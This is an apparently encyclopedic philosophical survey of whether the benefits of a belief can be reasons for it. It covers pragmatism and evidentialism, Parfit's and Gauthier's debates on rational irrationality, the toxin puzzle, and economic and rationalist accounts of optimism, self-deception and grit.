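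Singh has a good answer to the charge of special treatment, but accepts that it is unlikely to convert pragmatists. A thoroughgoing pragmatist would also judge fear and regret by their effects, and so would reject the rule the argument starts from. Since both sides have a unified theory, simplicity can't settle whether belief should be judged by its effects, like a raincoat, or by a different standard, as Singh thinks regret should be.

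### Can the two kinds of reason be weighed?

Many philosophers think that both evidence and benefits can be reasons for belief. Some of their examples come from ethics. Berislav Marušić argues that nobody can sincerely promise to do something without believing that she will do it. In Reisner's version, two social statisticians are getting married. They know the divorce rate and that they are probably no exception to it. If they have good reason to make their vows, they also seem to have reason to believe, against the evidence, that they will stay together. Sarah Stroud argues similarly that being a good friend involves discounting some of the evidence that one's friend has behaved badly.

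Reisner also uses a version of the mind-reading machine. It displays 2 if Alice expects 2, −2 if she expects −2, and 16 if she has no definite expectation, so suspending judgement doesn't work either. Before she forms a belief, she has no more evidence for 2 than for −2. Suppose she will win a prize for believing that the number will be −2. The prize seems a perfectly good reason to choose that belief, and choosing it won't lead her into error.

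In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal divides pluralists into two groups. Interactionists, who Fogal says include Reisner and Stephanie Leary, think the two kinds of reason together determine what a person ought to believe. Separatists think the two kinds can't be compared. On their view, the patient practically ought to believe she will recover and epistemically ought not to, and there is no further fact about what she ought to believe overall.

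Interactionists need to explain how the weighing works. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, doubts that they can, because the two kinds of reason balance differently. Suppose two equally reliable friends have counted the books in an office, and one says the number is odd while the other says it is even. Anyone who has heard both should suspend judgement. Now suppose that nobody has counted, but someone offers you $1,000 to believe the number is odd and $1,000 to believe it is even. If these offers are reasons for belief, you may believe either, and suspending judgement would be silly because you would get nothing. An interactionist who simply added up the reasons for each belief would have to treat the two cases alike.

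Evidentialists can easily explain this. On their view, the offers are reasons to get yourself to believe something, which is an action, and a person with equal reasons for two actions is always free to choose either. For example, someone with equally good reasons to walk home by the river and through the city may take either route.

One interactionist proposal is that benefits count only when the evidence is evenly balanced. But as Berker notes, balanced evidence favours suspending judgement over both belief and disbelief, so the two aren't tied for best. Suppose your two friends have counted, and you would get $1,000 for suspending judgement and more for believing that the number is odd. An extra penny surely wouldn't justify the belief, though an interactionist might think that an extra million dollars would. The benefit needed seems to depend on how strong the conflicting evidence is,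 so the proposal still requires weighing benefits against evidence.

In 2008 Reisner proposed a threshold above which only the practical stakes count and below which only the evidence does. Berker imagines a demon who will do something terrible if you believe a certain claim. Suppose the claim is that the number of books is odd, and the evidence is evenly balanced between odd and even. The threat rules out believing that the number is odd, but it gives you no reason to prefer suspending judgement to believing that the number is even, so Reisner's proposal allows either. But you should have suspended judgement before the threat, and the threat doesn't make an even number more likely.

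Reisner also described a version with two stages, in which whichever attitude the evidence favours gets a large fixed bonus when the practical reasons are weighed. This gives the right answer about the demon when the evidence is balanced, but a strange one as the evidence changes:

| Evidence about the books | What the two-stage version allows, given the demon |
|---|---|
| Favours an even number | Believing it is even |
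| Balanced | Suspending judgement |
| Strongly favours an odd number | Suspending judgement or believing it is even |

In the last row, the demon's threat outweighs the bonus for believing that the number is odd, and neither of the other two attitudes is better than the other. Stronger evidence that the number is odd has therefore made it acceptable again to believe that it is even.

Berker also considers Mark Schroeder's idea that balanced evidence itself creates a further reason to suspend judgement. This would let interactionists add up all the reasons in the same way. But the new reason would always have to be stronger than the reasons that produced it, which Berker finds mysterious. The argument shows that pluralists need a complicated rule to explain verdicts that evidentialists can explain simply. It doesn't prove that weighing is impossible, because, as Berker admits, nobody could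 examine every possible rule.

Fogal avoids most of the problem by holding that the two kinds of reason support different things. Suppose a demon will torture your family unless you fully believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Becoming slightly more confident won't satisfy him. The threat is a reason to be in a particular state, much as there are reasons to be free of debt or to have lower blood pressure. Now suppose a leading mathematician announces a proof of the same claim on 1 April. If you miss the joke, you have some reason to raise your confidence, by an amount that depends on how much mathematics you know. The announcement is a reason to respond in a certain way to what you have learned.

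Fogal concludes that benefits are genuine reasons for belief but seldom affect what a person should think here and now, because she usually can't respond to them directly. Instead they give her reason to do whatever would bring the belief about. There may be exceptions, as some defenders of voluntarism also think. When the evidence permits more than one attitude, a benefit might settle whether to believe or to suspend judgement. The patient's evidence is clearly against recovery, so this exception doesn't apply to her.

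### Can one argue fairly about pragmatism?

The arguments so far are all meant to show which side is right. *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* raises the objection that this approach already assumes evidentialism, because philosophers collect evidence for and against the two views and then believe the better supported one. A pragmatist who thinks that only benefits are reasons for belief should instead ask which view is more useful to believe.

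The paper's answer is pragmatism. Whenever the evidence and the benefits favour different beliefs, the pragmatist forms the beneficial belief and gains its benefits. Over a lifetime, these benefits add up to a practical reason to be a pragmatist. Only something unusual, such as a billionaire who bribes people to become evidentialists, would outweigh this reason.

This probably exaggerates the gains. An evidentialist can take the pill too, since she accepts that its benefits are a reason to take it. In the patient's case, she would then get the full expected utility of 23, rather than the 10 from refusing. And a pragmatist without a pill may be no better than anyone else at believing what would be useful. Becoming a pragmatist benefits a person only if it gives her useful beliefs that she wouldn't otherwise have acquired.

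The argument also has odd results for someone thinking of changing sides. If the evidence favours evidentialism and the benefits favour pragmatism, evidentialists and pragmatists each have what they regard as good reason to keep their view. If the evidence favours pragmatism and the benefits favour evidentialism, each has what they regard as good reason to switch, and once they have switched, to switch back.

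The paper proposes a formula for people who are undecided between evidentialism and pragmatism. It compares their credence in evidentialism, multiplied by the strength of the evidence for it, with their credence in pragmatism, multiplied by its usefulness. Strength of evidence is a ratio of probabilities, and usefulness is a ratio of utilities. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in evidentialism and 0.4 in pragmatism, and her evidence is 1.5 times as likely if evidentialism is true. The product for evidentialism is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If being a pragmatist has a utility of 23 and being an evidentialist has a utility of 10, the product for pragmatism is 0.4 × (23/10) = 0.92. This is larger, so by the formula she should become a pragmatist.

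But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to both utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it lowers their ratio to about 1.12 and the practical side to about 0.45, so the formula now implies that she should become an evidentialist. The paper mentions that the utilities need normalizing but gives no method. Without one, nobody can use the formula to decide what to believe. The original complaint still stands, since a committed pragmatist could refuse to settle the matter by evidence, though she would then have trouble explaining to anyone else why pragmatism is true.

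### What changes for the patient

Evidentialists and pragmatists can do the same expected-utility calculation before the patient takes the pill and give her the same advice. They disagree about the certainty she would have afterwards.

| View | Is the benefit a reason for the belief? | Is her certainty reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | No, only for taking the pill | No |
| Rinard's pragmatism | Yes | Yes, if the benefits outweigh the costs |
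| Reisner's threshold | Yes | Yes, if the stakes are high enough |
| Separatism | Yes | Practically yes, epistemically no |
| Fogal's pluralism | Yes, for being in that state | It may be good to have, but her evidence doesn't support it |

Pragmatists and evidentialists may still give the same advice. If the patient's sister finds the empty pill bottle, a pragmatist would tell the sister to hide it because the patient has good reason to stay certain. An evidentialist could also tell her to hide it because the belief, though unreasonable, is keeping the patient alive.

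Reisner tries to separate the views with a case in which there is nothing for you to do. Suppose something terrible will happen unless you believe a certain falsehood, and any attempt to cause the belief would cancel its good effect. You already believe it, though you have no desire to. Your belief has prevented a disaster, but an evidentialist has to say that nothing you did, wanted or believed was as it should be. Reisner thinks this is too high-minded. Although nobody should try to talk you out of the belief, an evidentialist could answer that having it was good luck, which is different from responding well to a reason.

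The dispute matters more where a person could form a belief directly in response to a benefit, without a pill or a hypnotist. Alice at the machine may be able to do this, and so may someone whose evidence permits either belief or suspended judgement. While making up their minds, they face the question of whether a prize is a reason to believe.

The patient has to act to bring about the belief before holding it, so evidentialists can approve of the act and still criticize the belief. Parfit similarly argued that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

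## Can it be rational to make oneself irrational?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that a person can have excellent reason to make himself irrational. His main case, Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, is named after Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats and bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner phoning the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

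If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may well kill him and his family before leaving, because they could tell the police the make and number of his car. If the owner ignores the threat, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he means it. The owner instead drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels around the room and tells the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. The robber can no longer use threats or pain to get the safe open, so he can only run. He also has less reason to kill the owner, who now looks unlikely to write down a number plate.

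The drug may lead the owner to hurt himself or his children before the police come. Because he has no gun, this risk is small compared with the danger that the robber will kill everyone. Parfit thinks that any plausible theory of rationality would approve of taking the drug. The owner's behaviour afterwards is still crazy, and Parfit calls it rational irrationality, meaning irrational behaviour that comes from a state it was rational to bring about. The case is a counterexample to the tempting principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it was rational to give yourself that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. It would be irrational for the owner to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but what he does under the drug is still irrational.

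### Kate's books

Parfit's other main example avoids a possible objection to the case of the drugged man, which is that he hardly chooses what he does. It concerns a writer called Kate, who knows exactly what she is doing and is not forced to do it. She thinks that whatever makes her happiest is best for her, and that it is irrational to do what she believes will be worse for her. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed for a while. If she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. By her own standards, she therefore acts irrationally whenever she overworks.

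Suppose her happiness would be 90 if she cared deeply about her books and never overworked, 70 if she cared deeply and sometimes overworked, and 40 if she cared too little to overwork. She would prefer 90, but if she cares that deeply she will sometimes overwork. She could weaken the desire, but then she would find her work boring and drop to 40. So she keeps the desire and accepts that she will occasionally act irrationally. Parfit thinks she can say that these acts are irrational but that she is not.

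One objection is that a theory of rationality can't demand the impossible, and Kate can't both have the best motives and always act as the theory requires. Parfit answers that the householder is in the same position. He acts irrationally if he doesn't drink the drug, and he acts irrationally soon afterwards if he does. If every plausible theory has this result, it can't be a special fault in the theory applied to Kate. Parfit also thinks that "can" has a weaker meaning here. Kate could have stopped work in the sense that matters, because only her own desires kept her at her desk.

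### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

Kate accepts the self-interest theory, on which the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit to the agent. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aim it gives her would make her achieve it less well. He sets aside people who pursue their interests badly, such as a thief who keeps getting caught. Kate, however, would be worse off as a purely self-interested person even if she never made a mistake.

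Parfit has another case for anyone who thinks that Kate is better off getting the books she wants. A driver breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other person there is a stranger with a car. The driver offers the stranger a large reward for a lift, but he can pay it only when he gets home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't do it. The stranger can tell, and the driver spends the night in the desert. He would have got home if he had been the kind of person who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

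Parfit denies that such cases refute the self-interest theory. The theory gives a person one aim, that her life go as well as possible. Being rational is not a further aim unless it is part of a good life. So the theory implies that the driver should make himself trustworthy if he can. If he could do this and doesn't, his night in the desert doesn't count against the theory, just as a patient's death doesn't count against a doctor whose advice the patient ignored.

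Perhaps the driver could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him. The self-interest theory would then imply that he should acquire a belief that contradicts it. If it implied that everyone should believe some other theory, it would be what Parfit calls self-effacing. Its followers might have to hire hypnotists to change their beliefs and make them forget why they had come. Parfit admits that this would make the truth about rationality depressingly convoluted, but he sees no reason to assume that it is simpler. A theory can be correct even if people would be better off not believing it. A critic might object that a theory nobody believes can't guide anyone, though this one would have guided its followers' decision to change their beliefs.

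### Gauthier and the coconut

David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have, so a rational disposition cannot produce irrational acts. He wanted to show that keeping agreements can be rational even when breaking them would bring a greater benefit. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) describes two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The first farmer is selling up and retiring to Florida after the harvest, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If his neighbour can tell that he would therefore break his word, the neighbour will not help, and he will harvest alone. Gauthier thinks a rational farmer would sincerely promise to help and then keep his promise.

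In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit tests this view on a less attractive disposition. Suppose you share a desert island with a man who has a bomb. It will go off unless he regularly dials a secret number, so killing him wouldn't help you. Neither of you can deceive the other, and he has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, even if it kills him. He uses the bomb to make you his slave. You free yourself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening you pointless. Then, in a careless moment, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. You ignore the threat, and he carries it out.

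It was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because you could expect this to free you at little risk. Parfit thinks it was plainly irrational to die rather than give up a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that your refusal was rational, because you had good reason to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. He later held that, for the refusal to be rational, you must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. Once you face the fatal threat, you no longer have that reason, so Gauthier does not have to call your refusal rational on his later view.

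Parfit then supposes that you would have died some time ago if you hadn't become a threat-ignorer, so the disposition has been good for you overall even if it kills you today. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so you could give up the coconut and soon be free. Gauthier's second version again implies that you should refuse. Parfit suggests that Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be making your life go better at the time you act. But a farmer who has already had his neighbour's help may gain nothing from still being trustworthy.

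| Acting on a disposition is rational if… | Refusing in the first story | Refusing with rescue at hand | Keeping a promise you could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|
| You had good reason to acquire it | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| You have reason to think acquiring it made your life better | Not rational | Rational | Rational |
| You have reason to think having it now makes your life better | Not rational | Not rational | Not rational |

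Gauthier needs a version that defends the promise without defending either refusal, and none of these does.

Parfit and Gauthier also disagreed about the robbery. Parfit reports that Gauthier argued the householder's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit replies with a case in which the robber saw the householder take the drug and already knows what it does. The householder now beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, but they still come from a useful disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that they are rational.

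Gauthier had also argued, in a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that such a policy requires only an intention or a disposition. The householder needs to be insane for a quarter of an hour but doesn't need to burn anything, and he can regret the fire as a side effect.

### Kagan's objection

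Gauthier also argued for his theory from the benefits of believing it. He started from the standard self-interest theory and claimed that people would do better if they believed his theory instead. The standard theory would then imply that it is rational to adopt his. He concluded that his theory was the true one.

Shelly Kagan pointed out the flaw in a letter to Parfit. The two theories contradict each other, since only Gauthier's makes it rational to keep a promise when doing so leaves one worse off overall. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what people should believe don't matter. Either way, the argument gives no support to Gauthier's theory.

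Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise. But to infer that his theory is true because it is useful, he would need to assume that a belief about which acts are rational is true whenever holding it is in our interests. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. The reward wouldn't make that belief true. Different people might also benefit from contradictory beliefs, which can't all be true. Gauthier himself had accepted that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

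Kagan's objection leaves open whether Gauthier's theory is true, but it shows that the theory's usefulness can't prove it. Similarly, the patient has a good reason to become certain that she will live, but that reason doesn't show that she will.

### The toxin puzzle

The householder and the patient both use a drug to get into a useful state of mind. Without a drug, even an enormous reward may not be enough to get someone into one. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), which Rinard used against evidentialists, describes such a case. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner finds at midnight tonight that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day, but you would receive the money hours before you were due to drink it.

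You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, which you will get if a scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. But you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You might plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out hypnosis, forgetting the terms, and paying a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. You could repeat "I will drink that toxin" until midnight, but you would have little hope of passing the scan.

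Kavka concludes that reasons to act limit what a person can intend, much as evidence limits what she can believe. In the toxin puzzle, you have a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to, although some dissent. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, discusses one explanation, that the benefits of having an intention aren't real reasons for the intention. Evidentialists say something very similar about belief.

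Gauthier accepts that you can't intend to drink the toxin if you think drinking it will be irrational, but he thinks drinking it will be rational. Suppose you could win the money by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that would release the toxin in the morning. That would be worth doing for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink must be better still, since you would be just as ill but would have a comfortable night.

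The couch shows that the money is worth drinking the toxin for, which Kavka doesn't deny. But on the couch you can't avoid the toxin once the night has begun. Without the straps, you wake up free and lose nothing by refusing to drink. Gauthier argues that people who reason this way in the morning can't form the intention to drink the night before, so they never get the money. He thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

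### What a defender of Gauthier can still say

Gauthier can reject the comparison between action and belief. A belief is true or false however the person reached it, so reasoning about what to believe has an independent target. Parfit treats action as if it had a similar target, whatever would make the agent's life go best from that moment on, but Gauthier denies that it does. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for a person's life, including the promises it enables her to make, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. A defender of this view could also stop calling the householder's crazy acts rational, since no deliberation leads to them.

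In 1994 Gauthier proposed that a person should keep a commitment if she expects to be better off keeping it than she would have been had she never made it. The farmer passes this test, because returning his neighbour's help still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. So does the person who drinks the toxin. Carrying out a threat that didn't deter normally fails the test, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if she had made no threat. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of carrying out deterrent threats, except as part of a policy that is beneficial overall, such as a firm's policy of retaliating when competitors cut prices. Even a policy can't justify carrying out an apocalyptic threat, because the harm would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

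The test closely resembles the second version in the table, so it handles the first coconut story but has trouble with the second. Gauthier himself raises another difficulty. Suppose a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting 0, an expected 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. He would therefore gain by promising to help whatever happens. But if his luck is bad, helping will leave him with 0, which is worse than if he had promised nothing, so the test lets him break his word. Because he knows this, the only promise he can sincerely make is to help if his luck is good. If his neighbour accepts, she gets 10 with his help and 0 without it, so she can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. She can get 9 by working alone, so she turns him down, and he ends up with 5.

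Gauthier objected that the standard theory makes people do worse because they are rational, and here his own theory does the same. A general policy of making such promises might help if its gains in good years made up for its losses in bad ones. But Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on those reasons will look best from every point in a person's life.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, tries to remove the conflict between act and aim by having agents change their aims. If the farmer came to care more about keeping promises than about his original goals, returning the help would serve his aims, but only because his values had changed.

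Gauthier's defence of acts that are worse for the agent doesn't apply to the patient's certainty, because he agrees that truth is the standard for beliefs. He accepts that a person's life may go better if she forms a belief that her evidence doesn't support, and that it can then be rational for her to form it. He and Parfit can agree, at least, that the patient should take the pill and that what she then believes will be irrational.

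## How would an agent pick the belief with the best consequences?

The patient's pill can only make her certain. If a drug could set her credence at any level, she could ask which level would serve her best. Economists have built models to answer such questions, treating a belief as having benefits and drawbacks.

### The pleasure of hoping and the cost of being wrong

Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), start from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. A woman who expects to be rich next year is happier now than one who doesn't. But she also saves less, so she will be worse off if she is wrong. In their model, a person has whatever beliefs give her the most well-being on average over her life, counting both what she looks forward to and what actually happens. They calculate this average using the true probabilities, not hers.

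A much simpler case than theirs shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a project has a true chance of 0.5 of succeeding. Believing that the chance is x gives its owner anticipation worth 0.2x. A mistaken belief also makes her plan badly, which costs her the square of her error. Her total is then

0.2x − (x − 0.5)².

| Believed chance | Anticipation | Loss from worse decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
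| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The best belief is 0.6. If she moves from the truth, 0.5, to 0.51, she gains 0.002 in anticipation and loses only 0.0001 through worse decisions. If she moved from 0.6 to 0.61, she would gain another 0.002 but lose 0.0021.

Brunnermeier and Parker find that this pattern holds quite generally. A small bias does little harm because a person with accurate beliefs has already chosen the best plan available, and plans close to the best one are nearly as good. Someone who ought to save $500 a month is almost as well off saving $495. But even slight optimism brings some pleasure. This supports a little optimism in someone whose beliefs are accurate, but not more optimism in someone who already has too much.

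The best belief also depends on how much is at stake in the decisions it affects. If the owner of the project used the same belief in ten equally important decisions, her losses would be ten times as large and the best belief would be only 0.51. Brunnermeier and Parker reach a similar conclusion about a worker who can insure her future income at a fair price. She does best to be optimistic and turn the insurance down if her income is fairly safe, but to see the danger and buy the insurance if her income is very risky, even though she will be less cheerful at first. Their model also explains why people buy lottery tickets, which lose money on average. A ticket's owner can dream about winning and exaggerate her chances, but the model doesn't let her expect to win without a ticket.

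### Confidence as a remedy for weak will

In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model, optimism is good only for the pleasure it gives, and any change it makes to a person's behaviour is a loss. William James's climber, who needs confidence to jump, doesn't fit this description. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), study people who benefit from confidence because it changes what they do.

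The people in their model make sensible plans but give too much weight to the present when they have to act. Suppose a project pays 100 if it succeeds, and a woman's true chance of success is 0.4. Planning ahead, she values the project at 40 and wants to do it if she rates the burden of the work at less than that. But when she has to start, she counts future benefits at half their value, so the project seems worth only 20, and she gives up if she rates the burden at 30. If she believed her chance was 0.8, the project would still seem worth 40 then, and she would work in exactly the cases where she had planned to. The ideal belief here is the true chance divided by the weight she gives to the future, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If she believed her chance was even higher, she would take on work that wasn't worth the effort.

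Such a person may have reason to avoid learning how able she is. The truth might discourage her if she is confident enough to work, but if she is already too discouraged to work, feedback can't make her work less, so she should look for it. Bénabou and Tirole use this motive for avoiding the truth to explain why some people drink before a test or fail to prepare for it, since a bad result then reveals little about their ability.

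In the model, she can only make herself more likely to forget bad news, for example by avoiding people who would remind her of it, rather than simply choose to believe 0.8. She also knows that she tends to do this. Suppose that her chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and that she gets bad news whenever it is 0.4. If she always forgets bad news, she can't learn anything from not remembering any. She will put her chance at 0.6 in either case, and will work only if the effort costs less than 30. The next table shows how well she does on average, judged by the values she has when planning ahead.

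| Cost of the effort | If she remembers bad news | If she forgets bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Works only when her chance is 0.8: 27.5 | Always works: 35 |
| 35 | Works only when her chance is 0.8: 22.5 | Never works: 0 |

Forgetting helps her with the easier task, because she no longer gives up when her chance is 0.4. It hurts her with the harder one, because even when her chance really is 0.8, as it is half the time, she can't trust her impression that things have gone well. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that self-deception is beneficial if the effort required is seldom great enough to put off someone who remembers no bad news.

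A person may also keep deceiving herself even when it harms her. Once she distrusts her memory, hiding another failure is unlikely to make her overconfident, so she has even less reason to be honest with herself. Bénabou and Tirole mention that Charles Darwin avoided this trap by immediately writing down facts that conflicted with his results, because he had noticed that he forgot them more easily than favorable ones.

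### Could anyone use these models on herself?

A person in the simplified case has to know that the true chance is 0.5 to work out that 0.6 is the best belief, and someone who knew that could hardly believe 0.6. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the problem by making the process "hard-wired and subconscious". The people in their model don't know that they are biased, so they can't work back to the true odds. The model might therefore explain why people are optimistic, but it doesn't give them a method for choosing their beliefs.

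In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, published on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no method can let an agent pick the belief with the best consequences. He considers someone who wants to choose rationally when to be rational, keeping only the biases that make her happy. To choose well, she needs an accurate view of what each bias would do, but that view removes the ignorance she wanted. She would then have to forget what she knows and also forget having forgotten it, as in the doublethink of George Orwell's *1984*. Her alternative is to stay biased without knowing the consequences, which Yudkowsky calls "willful stupidity".

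His example is a driver who is happier because she overrates her driving. She doesn't worry, but she also doesn't wear a seat belt. Whether she is better off overall depends on how likely she is to crash, and she can't judge that without knowing how well she really drives.

The argument is too strong if it is meant to cover every case. The patient needs to know only the recovery rates with and without the pill, not whether she will live, and a doctor could keep track of those rates after she has forgotten them. But Yudkowsky is right about most people, who have no such pill or doctor and don't know how biased they already are. Suppose the owner of the project thinks her belief is accurate when it is really 0.7. If she adds a small bias of 0.1 based on her calculation, she ends up at 0.8, and her total falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

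She also has to foresee everything else the belief will affect. The driver who thinks she is excellent may drive when tired and blame other people for her near misses. One comforting belief may also need others to support it, as with the father in Williams's example who wanted to believe that his drowned son was alive.

In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) model how a comforting view of a past choice can distort a later one. In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game sixty miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. He values the game at $180 and would pay $200 to avoid the drive, so he should stay at home, but then he would have to admit that buying the ticket was a mistake. If he can convince himself that the game is worth $300, buying the ticket and driving through the snow will seem no worse than never having bought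 it. So he may go, even though he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. He could also justify going by persuading himself that the roads aren't dangerous.

The theory predicts that people do this only when they can find a believable justification. If Bob had bought a financial option for $100, and using it in a snowstorm would lose him another $20, he would let it expire, because he couldn't persuade himself that losing more money was good. People can also do this when the stakes are high. Eyster and colleagues quote a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army who was asked in 1978 whether the years of violence had been worth it. He answered that the violence had achieved almost nothing, but that giving up would mean admitting that people had died for nothing.

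### Soares's useful inconsistencies

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a person who adopts a useful error must lose sight of the truth. Nate Soares, then a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thought he could adopt the error and still keep the truth in view. In Minding Our Way's *Dark Arts of Rationality*, he defends three techniques by arguing that people can't control their motivation directly and work much harder for some beliefs and goals than for others.

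One of Soares's techniques is to change a goal. A young woman wants to be a rock star, and she needs to make good music to become one. As long as music is only a means to fame, she practises reluctantly and writes dull songs. If she loved it for its own sake, she would play all day and be more likely to become famous, so Soares recommends that she learn to love it. He is talking about goals that feel like ends in themselves, not the considered values a person would defend on reflection. She also doesn't need to believe anything false, so this is the easiest of his techniques to accept.

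Another is compartmentalization, which means keeping a false belief for certain occasions while knowing that it is false. Soares thought his willpower ran out with use, but when he got tired while studying, he would tell himself that it never did, and he often found he could continue. He was also moderately confident that he could eventually understand any idea another person had understood, and he treated this as certain when a subject seemed too hard.

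This largely avoids Yudkowsky's objection, because Soares kept his real estimates and advised readers to check the false beliefs against them. But it is doubtful that he believed the false claims at all. He says he never fully did, and that acting as if he did was enough. If so, he was only encouraging himself, which even Clifford might have allowed.

What Soares calls willful inconsistency goes further. A person feels completely certain of something that she rejects when she thinks about it. Soares had made himself feel that there was a fixed deadline of about fifteen years before a dangerous AI arrived, though his considered view was that it might take decades and that other dangers might come first. He wanted the feeling so that he could work on this one problem full time. If a problem deserves 30% of the world's effort, it is more efficient for some people to spend all their time on it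 than for everyone to spend 30% of theirs, but a person who feels that her problem is only one among many finds it hard to work on nothing else. Soares warned that the technique could cause guilt and severe stress, and that gut feelings take over whenever one stops paying attention. He did not recommend it to others.

One critic had used similar tricks, such as remembering a flight as leaving half an hour earlier than it did. The tricks worked, but the critic came to think that someone who sometimes ignores signs of a mistake on purpose has to consider whether to ignore each new one, and so misses many that she would have wanted to notice. Soares replied that many people he knew lacked motivation, not accuracy. Some were cleverer than he was and reasoned better, but couldn't make themselves work. He also admitted that his own success might have come from luck or his genes rather than his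 techniques.

He later disowned the post. A note at the top now says readers can get all the same benefits "without once compromising your epistemics", that is, without believing anything they have reason to think false. The note doesn't explain how. Still, his change of mind counts against the techniques that involved false beliefs, because the main evidence for them was his own experience.

### Choosing how much evidence to require

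An agent may be able to benefit from confidence without adopting a false belief. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, ask why some people keep going with a difficult project when others give up. They think people often quit because they no longer expect to succeed, rather than because they give in to temptation. A writer whose work keeps being rejected has evidence that she won't succeed. Most successful novelists were rejected many times, but so were far more people who never succeeded.

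Suppose a graduate student values an academic career at 100 and a career in law, which she is sure she could have, at 50. If her credence in academic success is 0.6, staying has an expected value of 60, so she should stay. Several journals then reject her papers, and an impartial observer would lower the credence to 0.45. If she lowers hers to match, the expected value of staying falls to 45, and law becomes the better choice. A person who always switched at this point would rarely finish anything difficult, because nearly every long project goes through a period when it looks unlikely to succeed.

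Morton and Paul answer that evidence often allows more than one reasonable response. If 0.55 is also a reasonable credence after the rejections, the student may use the policy that leads to it, and she then has reason to stay. Under this policy, she needs more evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectations. Protection from despair is a reason for her to have the policy, but she never uses it as a reason to believe that she will succeed, so an evidentialist could accept the proposal.

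The student's policy has to be reasonable apart from its benefits, and it requires her to leave if the bad news continues. This makes it different from the policy of Odoj's Gregory, who demanded scientific proof about chicken only because he wanted to go on cooking it, though the two may sound alike. The student also doesn't have to know her true chances before adopting her policy, or forget afterwards that she adopted it.

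Morton and Paul reject some simpler ways to persevere. A person who refuses to reconsider her plans can't tell when she ought to quit. One who avoids unwelcome evidence, like a runner who never enters a race, won't find out what she needs to improve. Berislav Marušić holds that if doing something is up to us, we may settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons for doing it, and needn't predict it from the evidence. Morton and Paul reply that success in projects that call for grit is hardly ever up to us in this sense, since the student's career, for example, depends partly on editors.

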